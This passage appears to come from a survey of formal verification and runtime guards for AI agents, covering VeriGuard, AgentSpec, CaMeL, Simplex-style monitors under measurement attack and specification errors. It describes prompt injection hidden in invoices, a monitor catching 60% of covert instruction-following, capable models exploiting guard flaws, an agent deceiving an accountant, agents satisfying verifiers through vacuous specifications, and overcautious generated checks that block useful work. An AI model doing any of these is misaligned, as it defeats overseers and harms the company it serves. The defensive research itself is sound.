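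VeriGuard's tests show that a proof about a function does not guarantee a sound verifier. On a benchmark of web tasks with access rules, VeriGuard blocked 99% of forbidden actions with two of the three models tried and 100% with the third. On another benchmark, it reduced successful attacks to zero with all four models, but so did a plain language-model judge with no proof. Agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with the judge, for example 63% against 40% when using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

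An AgentSpec rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, before any transfer to someone outside the user's family, the agent must ask the user to confirm. Another response is to have the language model examine and correct its own plan. Under havoc, the corrected action could be anything, so a proof could not rely on this response, though it could rely on one that stops the agent. Conditions can also miss cases. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching the agent's code for a command such as `os.system("rm")`, but a program can delete files in other ways. With rules written by hand, AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe code executions. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of risky code.

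CaMeL tracks where each value came from, which the running total doesn't capture. One language model writes a plan from the user's request alone. Another reads untrusted material, such as an invoice, but has no access to tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, records the origin of each value and checks the policy before every tool call. If text hidden in an invoice changes the recipient of a payment, the interpreter's record still shows that the recipient came from the invoice, and a policy can forbid the payment for that reason. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks of this kind on the AgentDojo benchmark and kept task performance comparable.

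*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the interpreter's Python-like language as an obstacle to a stronger guarantee, because its exceptions and run-time types make programs hard to analyse in advance. For instance, a plan that halts only when it meets certain data reveals something about that data, even if it never sends the data anywhere. The paper proposes a dedicated language that makes the labels part of each value's type, so that a checker could reject a bad plan before it runs.

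Metere's approach is closest to Moon and Varshney's. It applies to *agent skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each package declares its capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network. Metere treats the language model as an adversary that can do anything the typed interface allows. A static analysis estimates the largest set of effects the scripts could have, and a type checker rejects tool calls outside the declared capabilities.

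Another method searches all sequences of calls up to a fixed length. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are at most 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million, which a computer can search. A proof by induction covers sequences of any length. The main property is coarser than a payment rule because it concerns only kinds of capability. A skill that declares network access satisfies the property whichever server it contacts.

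### Does a more capable model weaken the guarantee?

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as AI improves, because a more capable model chooses from the same set of typed actions as a weaker one, and the proof covers every choice. This argument is correct for the modelled system. Guarantees that depend on a model's training or stated reasoning can weaken, because a more capable model may behave differently in deployment or hide its reasons.

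As models improve, a deployed system can become less likely to keep its rule, because a more capable model may exploit a failure in the theorem's assumptions even though the theorem itself is unaffected. Whether a path around the guard exists depends on ordinary code, but a model can use that path only if it can find it. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program gain privileges it should not have had and went undiscovered for nearly ten years. A weak model confined by that kernel would probably never have found it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the observation that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs.

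The guarantee also depends on a narrow interface. If the interface includes the action "run this shell command", a policy that allows it also allows whatever the command does, including contacting the bank. A stricter policy could inspect the command first, but it would have to predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs, which Rice's theorem rules out in general. The practical protection would come from the sandbox around the shell, and the proof would add little.

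The guarantee does not cover whether the agent tells the truth, which can matter even for payments. If the agent persuades the accountant that a stranger is a new supplier, and the accountant adds the stranger to the approved list, a payment to the stranger satisfies the rule. A more persuasive model is more likely to succeed at this. The agent could also pay $1,000 every day to approved suppliers that have sent no invoices, which would cost the company $365,000 a year without violating the rule.

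### What such proofs cost

Proofs of this kind used to take so much work that they were limited to a few critical programs. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library large numbers of varied inputs and look for crashes. They turned each test into a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The input file can be anything under that size, just as havoc lets a model's output be anything.

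Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, says that the proofs came to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

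The fall in cost is large, but the comparison with seL4 is uneven. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of these proofs show only that a program does not crash, in a model of single-threaded execution on a RISC-V processor. A payment program could meet that standard and still send out $1,400 in a day. A better comparison, also reported by OpenNET, is Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification, but for the specialised task of translating material from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant.

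Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models suit the work of writing proofs because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. The model that writes the proof therefore needs no more trust than the purchasing agent, provided the checker is correct.

When proofs take less work, the trusted base can also shrink. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (October 2026) announced a machine-checked proof about the machine code of a complete Linux program. Experts guided AI models through the work. A proof about machine code doesn't depend on a compiler, whereas Moon and Varshney's trusted base includes the compiler that produces their Python.

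In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. The induction for the purchasing agent takes one paragraph, but somebody at the company still has to decide whether a refund lowers the day's total, and whether the day ends at midnight in the company's time zone or the bank's.

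## What must the verifier be able to observe?

The proof for the purchasing agent assumes that the stored total equals the money that has left the account that day. Suppose the company's accountant can also pay suppliers from the account by hand, and the guard has a record only of the agent's payments. The agent proposes its first payment of the day, for $400. If the accountant has paid nothing, the day's total will be $400, which the rule permits. If the accountant has already paid $700, the total will be $1,100, which breaks the rule. The guard has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. To be sound, it has to reject the payment even when the accountant has paid nothing.

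More computation would not help. The guard needs either another observation, such as the bank's own record of the day's payments, or a fact that rules out the bad case. For example, if the bank limits the accountant to $300 a day, the total after the agent's payment can be at most $700, so a sound guard can accept the payment. Complete mediation would not help either, because it brings every payment by the agent to the guard without the information needed to judge it.

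### The most permissive sound guard

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. Fix the run so far and the action that the system proposes next. Let *R* be a set of possible worlds, meaning states that the outside world might be in. *R* must contain every state that can actually occur at this point, and it may contain others. Let obs(*w*) be everything the guard can observe in world *w*, and let *A*(*w*) mean that the action is acceptable in *w*. An observation-based guard *g* assigns a verdict to each observation, and it is sound if

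for every *w* in *R*, *g*(obs(*w*)) = accept implies *A*(*w*).

The most permissive sound guard, *g*\*, follows this rule:

*g*\*(*o*) = accept exactly when *A*(*w*) holds for every *w* in *R* with obs(*w*) = *o*.

If *g*\* rejects an observation *o*, then *R* contains a world that produces *o* and in which the action is unacceptable, so any guard that accepts *o* is unsound. By the same theorem, exact acceptance, where the guard accepts every acceptable case and nothing else, is possible if and only if *A* has the same value in any two worlds that produce the same observation.

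In the payment example, a world is the amount *b* that the accountant has paid, and the agent's payment of $400 is acceptable if *b* + 400 ≤ 1,000. If *R* contains every *b* from 0 to 1,000, *g*\* rejects the payment, because the condition fails whenever *b* is above 600. If *R* contains only values up to 300, *g*\* accepts it. Enlarging *R* can only turn acceptances into rejections. If an engineer is unsure which worlds are possible, including too many can make the guard reject some good actions, but leaving out a world that can occur may make it unsound.

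*g*\* can reject an acceptable action. If the guard rejects the $400 with the message "daily limit exceeded", the message is false on days when the accountant has paid nothing. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can safely report a reason only if that reason holds in every world that fits the observation. Here, the guard should report that it could not confirm the day's total.

The theorem covers only actions that the guard can block. Suppose the guard reads the bank's record at noon and correctly accepts the agent's $400 payment, and the accountant then pays $700 at one o'clock. The accountant's payment pushes the day's total over the $1,000 limit, and the guard cannot block it. To keep the total within the limit all day, the company would also need to limit the accountant's payments.

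### A check that has gone stale

Alglave and Cousot's main example is an agent that helps a user, Oma, renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and notes that it passed. Oma then changes one of her answers. The note stays in the agent's context, the text the model works from, but it is evidence only about the earlier draft. An agent that relied on it could submit a form that nobody had checked.

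In the version analysed with the theorem, Oma makes her edit before the agent asks to mark the draft as ready, and the run's log does not contain the edit. Two services could supply the guard with observations.

| World | Readiness service | Edit observer | Marking the original draft ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft unchanged | No report | No report | Acceptable |
| Oma has edited the draft | No report | Reports an edit | Unacceptable |

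With the readiness service alone, a guard can't tell the two worlds apart, so a sound guard must reject the request in both. With the edit observer, it can accept the request in the first world and reject it in the second. The log doesn't record the edit, so studying it more carefully wouldn't help.

If the log does contain the edit, the guard can detect the stale check. Each check has to name the draft it examined, and the guard searches the log for a later event that invalidates the check. After the edit, the agent needs a new photograph check, a new form check and a new confirmation from Oma. An acceptance can go stale in the same way, so Alglave and Cousot's software checks the state again immediately before the action and issues a permission that works only once.

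One test of the software used two exports of a passport form to PDF, one of the current draft and one of a draft edited after confirmation. Both exports had the necessary permissions and matched the required pattern of events, but the full check accepted the first and rejected the second before it took place. In a separate set of eight cases, the full check rejected all five invalid ones, whereas a check of permissions and interfaces alone rejected one. The cases were synthetic and involved no live language model, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often real agents rely on stale checks.

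### Choosing what to observe

Each additional observation takes effort to collect, so an engineer may want the smallest sufficient set. Alglave and Cousot show that a set of services is sufficient exactly when, for every pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable world, at least one service returns different results in the two. Checking a given set is easy, taking about *m* × *a* × *b* comparisons for *m* services, *a* acceptable worlds and *b* unacceptable ones.

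Deciding whether some set of at most *k* services is sufficient is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether *k* sets from a given collection can together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the pairs of worlds, and each service covers the pairs it can tell apart. The original problem remains NP-complete even if every service returns only yes or no and only one world is unacceptable.

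This is less of an obstacle when a system has few candidate services. Twenty services have about a million subsets, which a computer can try one by one. Listing the worlds is likely to be harder, because the table can include payments by the accountant only if somebody has thought of that possibility.

### Correct checks on the wrong input

A checker can also lack information because another part of the system chooses its input. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) built a system in which a language model split each mathematics problem into subproblems, an exact checker based on a symbolic algebra library tested the solutions, and a final step combined them. The checker gave the right verdict in all 42 of its unit tests. But in three attempts at the same 20 problems, the whole system solved 16, 15 and 13, while the language model without the checker solved all 20 each time.

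Yin traced the verification failures to what the checker received. In some cases the model split the problem wrongly, and the checker correctly confirmed the answer to a different question. In others the subproblem solutions passed, but the step that combined them changed the answer, and the checker never received the final version. The same verified subproblems can precede a right or a wrong final answer, so a verifier that receives only the subproblems would have to reject every final answer to be sound. A check that Yin added on the final answer caught a case where the system had given the interval [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1].

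Another problem had two solutions, *a* = 0 and *a* = 2, but the system proposed only *a* = 2. The checker substituted 2 into the condition, found that it held, and passed the answer. Substitution can confirm each proposed value, but it cannot detect one that the model left out. Yin's remedy is to give the checker the equation and have it compute all the solutions for comparison. This works only if the algebra library can fully solve the equation and the equation is the right one, so the original difficulty returns if the model under test writes the equation.

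The experiment used one family of models and tests that Yin designed. The model alone scored 20 out of 20, so the checker could not improve accuracy, and the result is not evidence that checkers usually make systems worse. It does show that 42 correct verdicts on unit tests are weak evidence that the system around the checker is sound.

Yin found a related limit in a monitor that checked a model's output for signs that the model had followed instructions hidden in its input. The monitor detected 60% of the cases in which the model followed such an instruction without mentioning it. A judge that scores screenshots is limited in the same way when none of them shows the decisive moment.

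### What an unfinished run can reveal

A guard that works during a run also lacks information about the future. Schneider's result that a guard which can only halt the system enforces nothing but safety properties follows from three conditions on the test *P* that the guard applies to runs:

1. The guard judges each run by itself, so the policy must have the form "*P* holds for every run of the system".
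2. If *P* fails for the beginning of a run, it fails for every continuation. The system might stop at that point, so the guard cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. If *P* fails for a run, it already fails for some finite beginning of that run, because the guard has to reject at a definite step.

Together these conditions define a safety property. Liveness properties don't meet the third condition, because only an infinite run can violate them. For example, if the property is that an overdue invoice is eventually paid, the payment could always come at the next step.

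Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) cites a theorem that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "pay every approved invoice exactly once" splits into "never pay an invoice twice" and "eventually pay every approved invoice". A guard can enforce the first part. For the second, the company needs a proof about the payment system or a deadline after which somebody checks that the invoice was paid.

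A guard also can't enforce some safety properties, like the 30-day deadline for paying invoices. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, since a guard can't stop time from passing. If the rule instead limits the wait to a fixed number of execution steps, the guard can enforce it by halting the system before it exceeds the limit. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a later extension of Schneider's model that generalizes this distinction by separating actions that a guard can only observe from actions that it can also prevent. The accountant's payments belong to the first group even when the guard reads the bank's record.

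A guard's memory also limits what it can enforce. Ligatti and colleagues' stronger guard, which can hold back a payment until the matching accounting entry arrives, must store every action it withholds. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) recounts the result that such guards, if their memory is finite, can enforce exactly those properties that a finite-state machine can check when every loop in the machine passes through an acceptable state. If a loop had no such state, an agent could repeat it forever while the list of withheld actions kept growing.

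### Properties that compare runs

Some requirements depend on what the agent would have done in other runs. Suppose a supplier asks the purchasing agent when payment will arrive, and the reply must not depend on the company's bank balance, which is secret. If the agent replies "within 30 days", even a complete record of the run doesn't show whether it would have replied "tomorrow" if the balance had been larger.

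Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, with each system described by all its possible runs. One example, *observational determinism*, requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to an outsider continue to look the same, even if their secrets differ.

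A single pair of runs can refute observational determinism. A tester who can restart the agent with a different balance and the same question may find such a pair, but even a thousand pairs with matching replies prove nothing about balances the tester did not try. A language model's output is partly random, so its replies may differ even when the balance is the same. The tester then has to compare how often each reply occurs.

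Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*, with no rule for choosing among them. This system satisfies the policy that the *possible* outputs do not depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are possible whatever *h* is. But suppose the system chooses *h* 98% of the time, and 0 and 1 each 1% of the time. Its output then equals the secret bit 99% of the time. A secrecy policy for a system that makes random choices therefore has to limit how much the probability of each output depends on the secret, as well as which outputs are possible.

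The same example shows that refinement can destroy secrecy. A system that always outputs *h* does only what the original could do, so it is a refinement, but it reveals the secret every time. Moon and Varshney's refinement theorem is unaffected because its policies are conditions on single steps. For the same reason, an engineer could not use the theorem to carry this kind of secrecy over from an abstract model to its implementation.

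Like secrecy, the requirement "the average response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast. "The average response time within each run is under one second" is an ordinary property, and a verifier can tell from the record of a single run whether that run satisfies it.

### Handing control to a fallback

Refusing a payment works well because the money stays in the account. But a robot heading for a wall keeps moving if a guard refuses its next steering command, so the guard must substitute another command. The *Simplex architecture*, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, provides one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an unverified primary controller that normally runs the machine, a verified backup controller that is ready to take over, and a monitor that checks for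 imminent violations and triggers the switch between them. The primary controller can be a neural network.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but no braking system can stop it in time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) distinguishes three regions, each contained in the next. While the machine is in the *trigger region*, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. From anywhere in the *recoverable region*, the fallback can bring the machine back without an accident. The *safe region* contains every state in which no accident has happened. A monitor that waits until the machine reaches the edge of the safe region may switch too late.

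Calculating the recoverable region is difficult. An estimate that is too large makes the system unsafe, and one that is too small makes the monitor take control from the learned controller unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduced these unnecessary takeovers for a wheeled robot that follows a path. They calculated recoverable regions for several fallback controllers in advance, and the monitor used the ones that fitted the current situation. The system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a controller trained to imitate examples. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than 10% of the time between commands.

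The fallback does not need to be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification with checks during operation and proved the architecture safe. In one of their case studies, neural network controllers provably avoided collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

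### When some measurements are wrong

The monitor in a Simplex system acts on measurements, and the usual safety proof assumes that they reveal the true state of the machine. Al-Eryani asks what happens when an adversary controls some of the measurements in a mobile phone network where a learned controller moves load between cells. Some measurements come from customers' phones. Others are counters that the base stations compute internally, and the adversary in this model cannot alter these counters.

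If two thermometers in one room read 20°C and 30°C, and at most one is wrong, nobody can tell which. With three thermometers, at least two must agree on the correct temperature. In general, finding the correct temperature when up to *q* thermometers may be wrong takes at least 2*q* + 1 thermometers. That many is enough because if two different temperatures could each explain the readings with at most *q* thermometers wrong, at most 2*q* would be wrong under one explanation or the other. At least one thermometer would then be right under both, which is impossible because the temperatures differ.

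A network is more complicated, because each channel measures only part of the state and the state changes over time. Al-Eryani's condition is *2q-sparse observability*, which means that after removing any 2*q* channels, the history of the remaining ones still determines the full state. The theorem assumes exact measurements apart from the corrupted ones, no delay in switching, and a monitor that switches only after the state has left the trigger region. Under these assumptions,

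the system stays safe whatever the learned controller does and whichever *q* channels are corrupted, if and only if it is 2*q*-sparse observable.

The "only if" part also assumes that the learned controller can push the system into the states that the remaining measurements do not reveal.

A second theorem weakens the condition. The monitor needs only the quantities that decide whether the system is safe, not the full state, so it is enough that the remaining channels always determine those quantities. On a ring of six cells with six phone-based channels and two trusted counters, the network could withstand one corrupted channel when safety depended on every cell, two when it depended on one cell or on two opposite cells, and three when it depended only on the total load. For both groups of three cells that Al-Eryani tried, the network could withstand only one.

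Knowing which channels could be corrupted helps more. The next table shows how many corrupted channels the ring could withstand when safety depended on every cell.

| Trusted counters | Do they determine the state alone? | Any channel may be corrupted | Only phone-based channels may be corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | Yes | 3 | 6 |

With three trusted counters, the monitor can determine the state without using any of the six phone-based channels, so it doesn't matter how many of them are wrong. The position of the counters also matters. With two counters in neighbouring cells, the ring can withstand two corrupted channels, but with two on opposite sides it can withstand only one. Finding the cheapest set of trusted counters that determines the state is a covering problem, like Alglave and Cousot's choice of services, and is hard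 in general.

If the condition fails, a monitor can still keep the system safe by switching whenever *any* state that fits the measurements lies outside the trigger region. This is the same rule as *g*\* and has the same drawbacks. The monitor will sometimes take control from a learned controller that was working correctly, and an adversary who can push the network to the edge of the trigger region can force the switch at will. In one simulation, a monitor that followed this rule kept the largest load deviation at 0.58, below the limit of 1. A monitor that used only a single state that fitted the measurements let the network leave the safe region at step 16.

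Ordinary measurement noise makes unnecessary switches more likely. Let *v* be a bound on the noise, τ the load deviation at which the monitor switches, and τ₀ the smaller deviation up to which the operator wants the learned controller to keep running. Let γ measure how strongly a difference in the safety-relevant quantities shows up in the channels that remain after removing the worst 2*q*. The cautious monitor is safe at any noise level within the bound, but it avoids unnecessary switches if and only if

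γ ≥ 2*v* / (τ − τ₀).

In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20. With *v* = 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.6, so the learned controller can operate. With *v* = 0.1, it is 2.0, and the monitor may take over unnecessarily.

Al-Eryani applies the same argument to proposals for supervising a group of learned agents by checking whether their messages agree. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages has no trusted channel, so it cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel. In a simulation with five agents, each correctly reported what followed from the data it received. No agent's trust score fell below 0.48, yet the network left the safe region. The same monitor did catch a simpler fault, lowering one agent's score from 1.00 to 0.02 when that agent's report was wrong. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence if they all depend on data that an adversary can influence.

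Even with correct measurements, a system can become unsafe if its fallback is too weak. When an adversary created real extra traffic in one cell, the monitor had accurate data and switched to the fallback on time. The network stayed safe with up to 2 additional sessions per period, but with 5 the load was more than the fallback could handle.

The budgets come from a simplified linear model of a small network and assume that the same channels stay corrupted throughout. Al-Eryani's claims are about the mechanisms, not the particular numbers. Basing the safety condition on total load raised the number of tolerable corrupted channels in 78% of 32 further configurations, but never in networks arranged as a chain. The numbers are also sensitive to errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the ring's behaviour from 400 samples, with an error of about 0.14%, the exact test gave a budget of three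 corrupted channels when the true budget was one, because the estimated model made some undetectable differences between states look detectable. Counting only differences above a stated minimum strength corrected the budget to one.

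## What if the specification or the model of the world is wrong?

The company can lose money even if the proof for the purchasing agent is correct. Suppose a supplier sends the same $400 invoice on Monday and Tuesday, and the agent pays it both times. The supplier is on the approved list and neither day's total exceeds $1,000, so the verifier correctly accepts both payments. But the company wanted to pay only what it owed, and it has overpaid by $400.

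The connection to the bank could also drop just after the bank has carried out a $400 order. The payment software receives no confirmation, so it sends the order again, and the bank carries it out a second time. The code adds only $400 to the stored total *T*. If this happens twice in one day, *T* is 800 but $1,600 has left the account. The induction depended on the assumption that a payment of *a* takes exactly *a* out of the account, which is false here.

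With the duplicate invoice, the specification misses the intended property. With the repeated order, the *environment model*, which is the verifier's description of how the outside world can behave, omits something the bank can do. Let φ(*r*) mean that run *r* satisfies the specification, and ι(*r*) that it has the intended property. Let *M* be the set of runs that the environment model allows, and *W* the set of runs that can really occur. The proof establishes that

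every accepted run *r* in *M* satisfies φ(*r*),

but the company wants to know that

every accepted run *r* in *W* satisfies ι(*r*).

The second statement follows from the first if *M* contains all of *W* and φ(*r*) implies ι(*r*) for every accepted run *r* in *W*. A theorem prover alone can't settle either condition, because nobody has a complete formal description of the world or of what the company wants.

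### Specifications that rule nothing out

Some specifications are so weak that proving them is worthless. A specification is *vacuous* if it holds only because it never applies to anything. "Every payment in list *L* went to an approved payee" is vacuous if the code records payments somewhere else, since *L* stays empty. A *tautological* specification just redescribes the code. "The program pays exactly when its check accepts" would be true even if the check accepted every payment.

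Such mistakes can be hard to spot. In the proof assistant Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose an engineer uses natural numbers and writes the daily limit as "1,000 minus the day's payments is at least 0". This is true even after payments of $1,600, because Lean evaluates 1,000 − 1,600 as 0. The condition holds for any amount of payments, so it can be proved in one line, but the proof doesn't show that the system stays within the limit.

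The danger grows when a language model writes both the specification and the proof, because a weak specification is easier to prove. The pipeline that produced Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow proofs has two defences against this, one of which is an *information barrier*. The step that derives the safety property receives a description of the interface and a trusted template but not the code, so it cannot copy what the code does. Later steps receive the code but can't weaken the property.

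The other defence is a series of three gates that every generated specification must pass:

1. *Resolution.* The Dafny text must parse and pass type checking within 30 seconds.
2. *Vacuity.* The pipeline strips the proof's main invariant down to a minimal condition and empties the supporting lemmas. Dafny must reject this gutted version. If Dafny accepts it, the specification demanded almost nothing.
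3. *Discrimination.* A language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof, and Dafny must reject that version too.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times, with and without the barrier on each of two example agents. For an agent that reads files, the template matched what the agent does, and the barrier made little difference. The specification produced without the barrier contained some traces of the code, such as line numbers in comments, but it was not tautological.

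The second agent retrieves documents before it answers, and the template had no fields for its particular effects. With the barrier, the model used one of the template's fields as a stand-in, and the resulting condition constrained the agent. Without the barrier, the model left the field unwritten, so the safety condition applied to an empty list and was true whatever the agent did.

This vacuous condition passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted the final proof. The gates test whether the proof depends on its invariant, but not whether the list ever contains anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. For the purchasing agent, an engineer could do this by showing one run in which *L* contains a payment.

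Four runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. No tautological specification appeared even without the barrier, so the experiment doesn't show that the barrier is needed to prevent them. The barrier did prevent one vacuous condition, which it wasn't designed to do.

### Errors in published specifications

Lean benchmarks, which are collections of mathematical problems written in Lean and used to test theorem-proving models, offer a larger sample of formal statements that people rely on. The scores are open to dispute even though Lean checks every proof, because it checks the proof against the formal statement, which may differ from the problem that somebody meant to pose.

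Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the statement or a proof that no case meets its conditions. Most findings are only warnings and the versions share many problems, so neither number is an error rate. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398, largely because its files declared axioms, which a prover can cite without proving them.

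One problem in an early version of the CombiBench benchmark concerned the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean statement required that no smaller number be a period, but the chosen definition made this impossible. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. An environment model can fail in the same way. If one assumption is that the bank executes every order at once, and another is that it executes none at weekends, then no run with a Saturday payment satisfies both, and a proof from these assumptions would hold trivially for Saturday payments.

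Faulty problem statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two proving models on 20 problems with proven defects. Neither model solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After they corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Some other statements were weaker than the original problems and so easier to prove, and repairing those lowered the scores. For an outer verifier, a specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is unprovable, because a bad system can pass with a valid proof.

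Language models can help find these errors, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. It was much better at finding missing conditions than at finding statements that misrepresent the original problem, which takes more understanding.

A prover sometimes exposes a mistake in the specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, solved a problem from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version of the problem was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the specification. An agent searching for a way to satisfy its verifier can find the same kind of shortcut, but no mathematician would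 be there to notice that it was too easy.

### Can models translate rules into logic?

Most companies write their rules in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into a formal specification. In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck of the whole field, and report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations had the right meaning. Both figures come from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which models turn descriptions of puzzles into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o got the lower score without additional training, and Gemma 2 27B got the higher one after training on the task.

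Both figures come from puzzles about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The models had to describe the starting position and the goal of each puzzle, so neither figure measures how well they translate safety rules. Many errors came from models adding type declarations that the puzzle's definition did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations.

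The more lasting result is the gap between writing a solvable problem and writing the right one. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% matched the description, so in about 70% of cases it would have returned a valid solution to the wrong problem.

Newer models do much better on a related task. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested translation of robot commands and other sentences into *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. The table gives the percentage correct.

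| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' small local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that name numbered places and objects | 91.0 | 88.5 | 80.0 |
| Sentences whose formulas have shapes absent from the training data | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.3 |
| Commands for a mine rover with a fixed vocabulary | 97.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

The small model answers multiple-choice questions about the command, and ordinary code assembles the answers into a formula. The formulas are therefore always well formed, but on the first test one in five was wrong. For example, a correct translation of the rule "make no payment until the manager approves" is ¬*pay* W *approve*, where W means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. The formula □(*pay* → ◇*approve*) is also well formed, but it permits the agent to pay first and get approval later.

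Even at the best of these rates, a human still needs to review the translations. If a model translates each rule correctly with probability 0.972, the chance that it gets all the rules in a 20-rule policy right is 0.972²⁰, or about 57%, assuming errors are independent. At 0.74 per rule, the chance is about 0.2%. Accuracy was highest where the vocabulary was small and fixed, which suggests that companies should define their terms before they ask a model to translate their rules.

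### Letting a model write the checks

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, uses this division of labour. A language model writes the properties once, and exact code then tests them during every run. The model takes a policy document, such as a shop's rulebook, and splits it into rules. It then writes a small program to check each rule and lists the events that should trigger each check. One rule requires the refund for a cancelled order to go back to the original payment source. When the agent tries to cancel an order, the generated program compares the refund account with the original payment source and blocks the cancellation if they differ.

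Each check returns true, false or unknown. If the result is false, the agent receives an explanation and can try again. After five corrections, the system returns no solution. Checks run in parallel with the agent's reasoning, but actions with external effects must wait for the result.

Reading this generated code would be tedious, so a second version of interwhen uses Lean. The model writes a formal specification of the policy, then the checking programs, then proofs that each program accepts exactly what its part of the specification allows. A person needs to review only the specification. On a benchmark of telephone-company support tasks, an agent built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 32% without checks, 84% with the Lean checks and 88% with Python checks that people had validated.

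These proofs cannot detect a fault in the policy document. In the telephone tasks, the policy let an agent top up a customer's data by "at most 2GB", but the benchmark required exactly 2GB. An agent that added 1GB would have satisfied a perfect translation of the policy but failed the task. Checks derived from the policy alone raised the score only from 32% to 42%. The score rose to 71% after Bhat and colleagues added rules that the policy had left out, and to 88% after they added checks on whether the agent had completed the user's request. Since they found the missing rules by studying some of the agent's runs on the benchmark, a company with a new policy might start closer to 42%.

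Vague policies caused the opposite problem, because the checks generated from them were cautious and sometimes blocked useful work. For example, one rule in a general safety benchmark barred agents from calling tools "before obtaining the necessary information".

Bhat, Chanda and colleagues claim "100% soundness" for interwhen in an abstract on Microsoft's website. This can only mean soundness relative to the generated checks, and only if the checks receive the right values. A language model extracts some of those values from the agent's text, as in VeriGuard. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues found extraction errors in 0.04% of the states in a maze task and in none of 14,600 tool calls, so in their tests the incomplete policy mattered far more than extraction errors.

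### Guaranteed Safe AI

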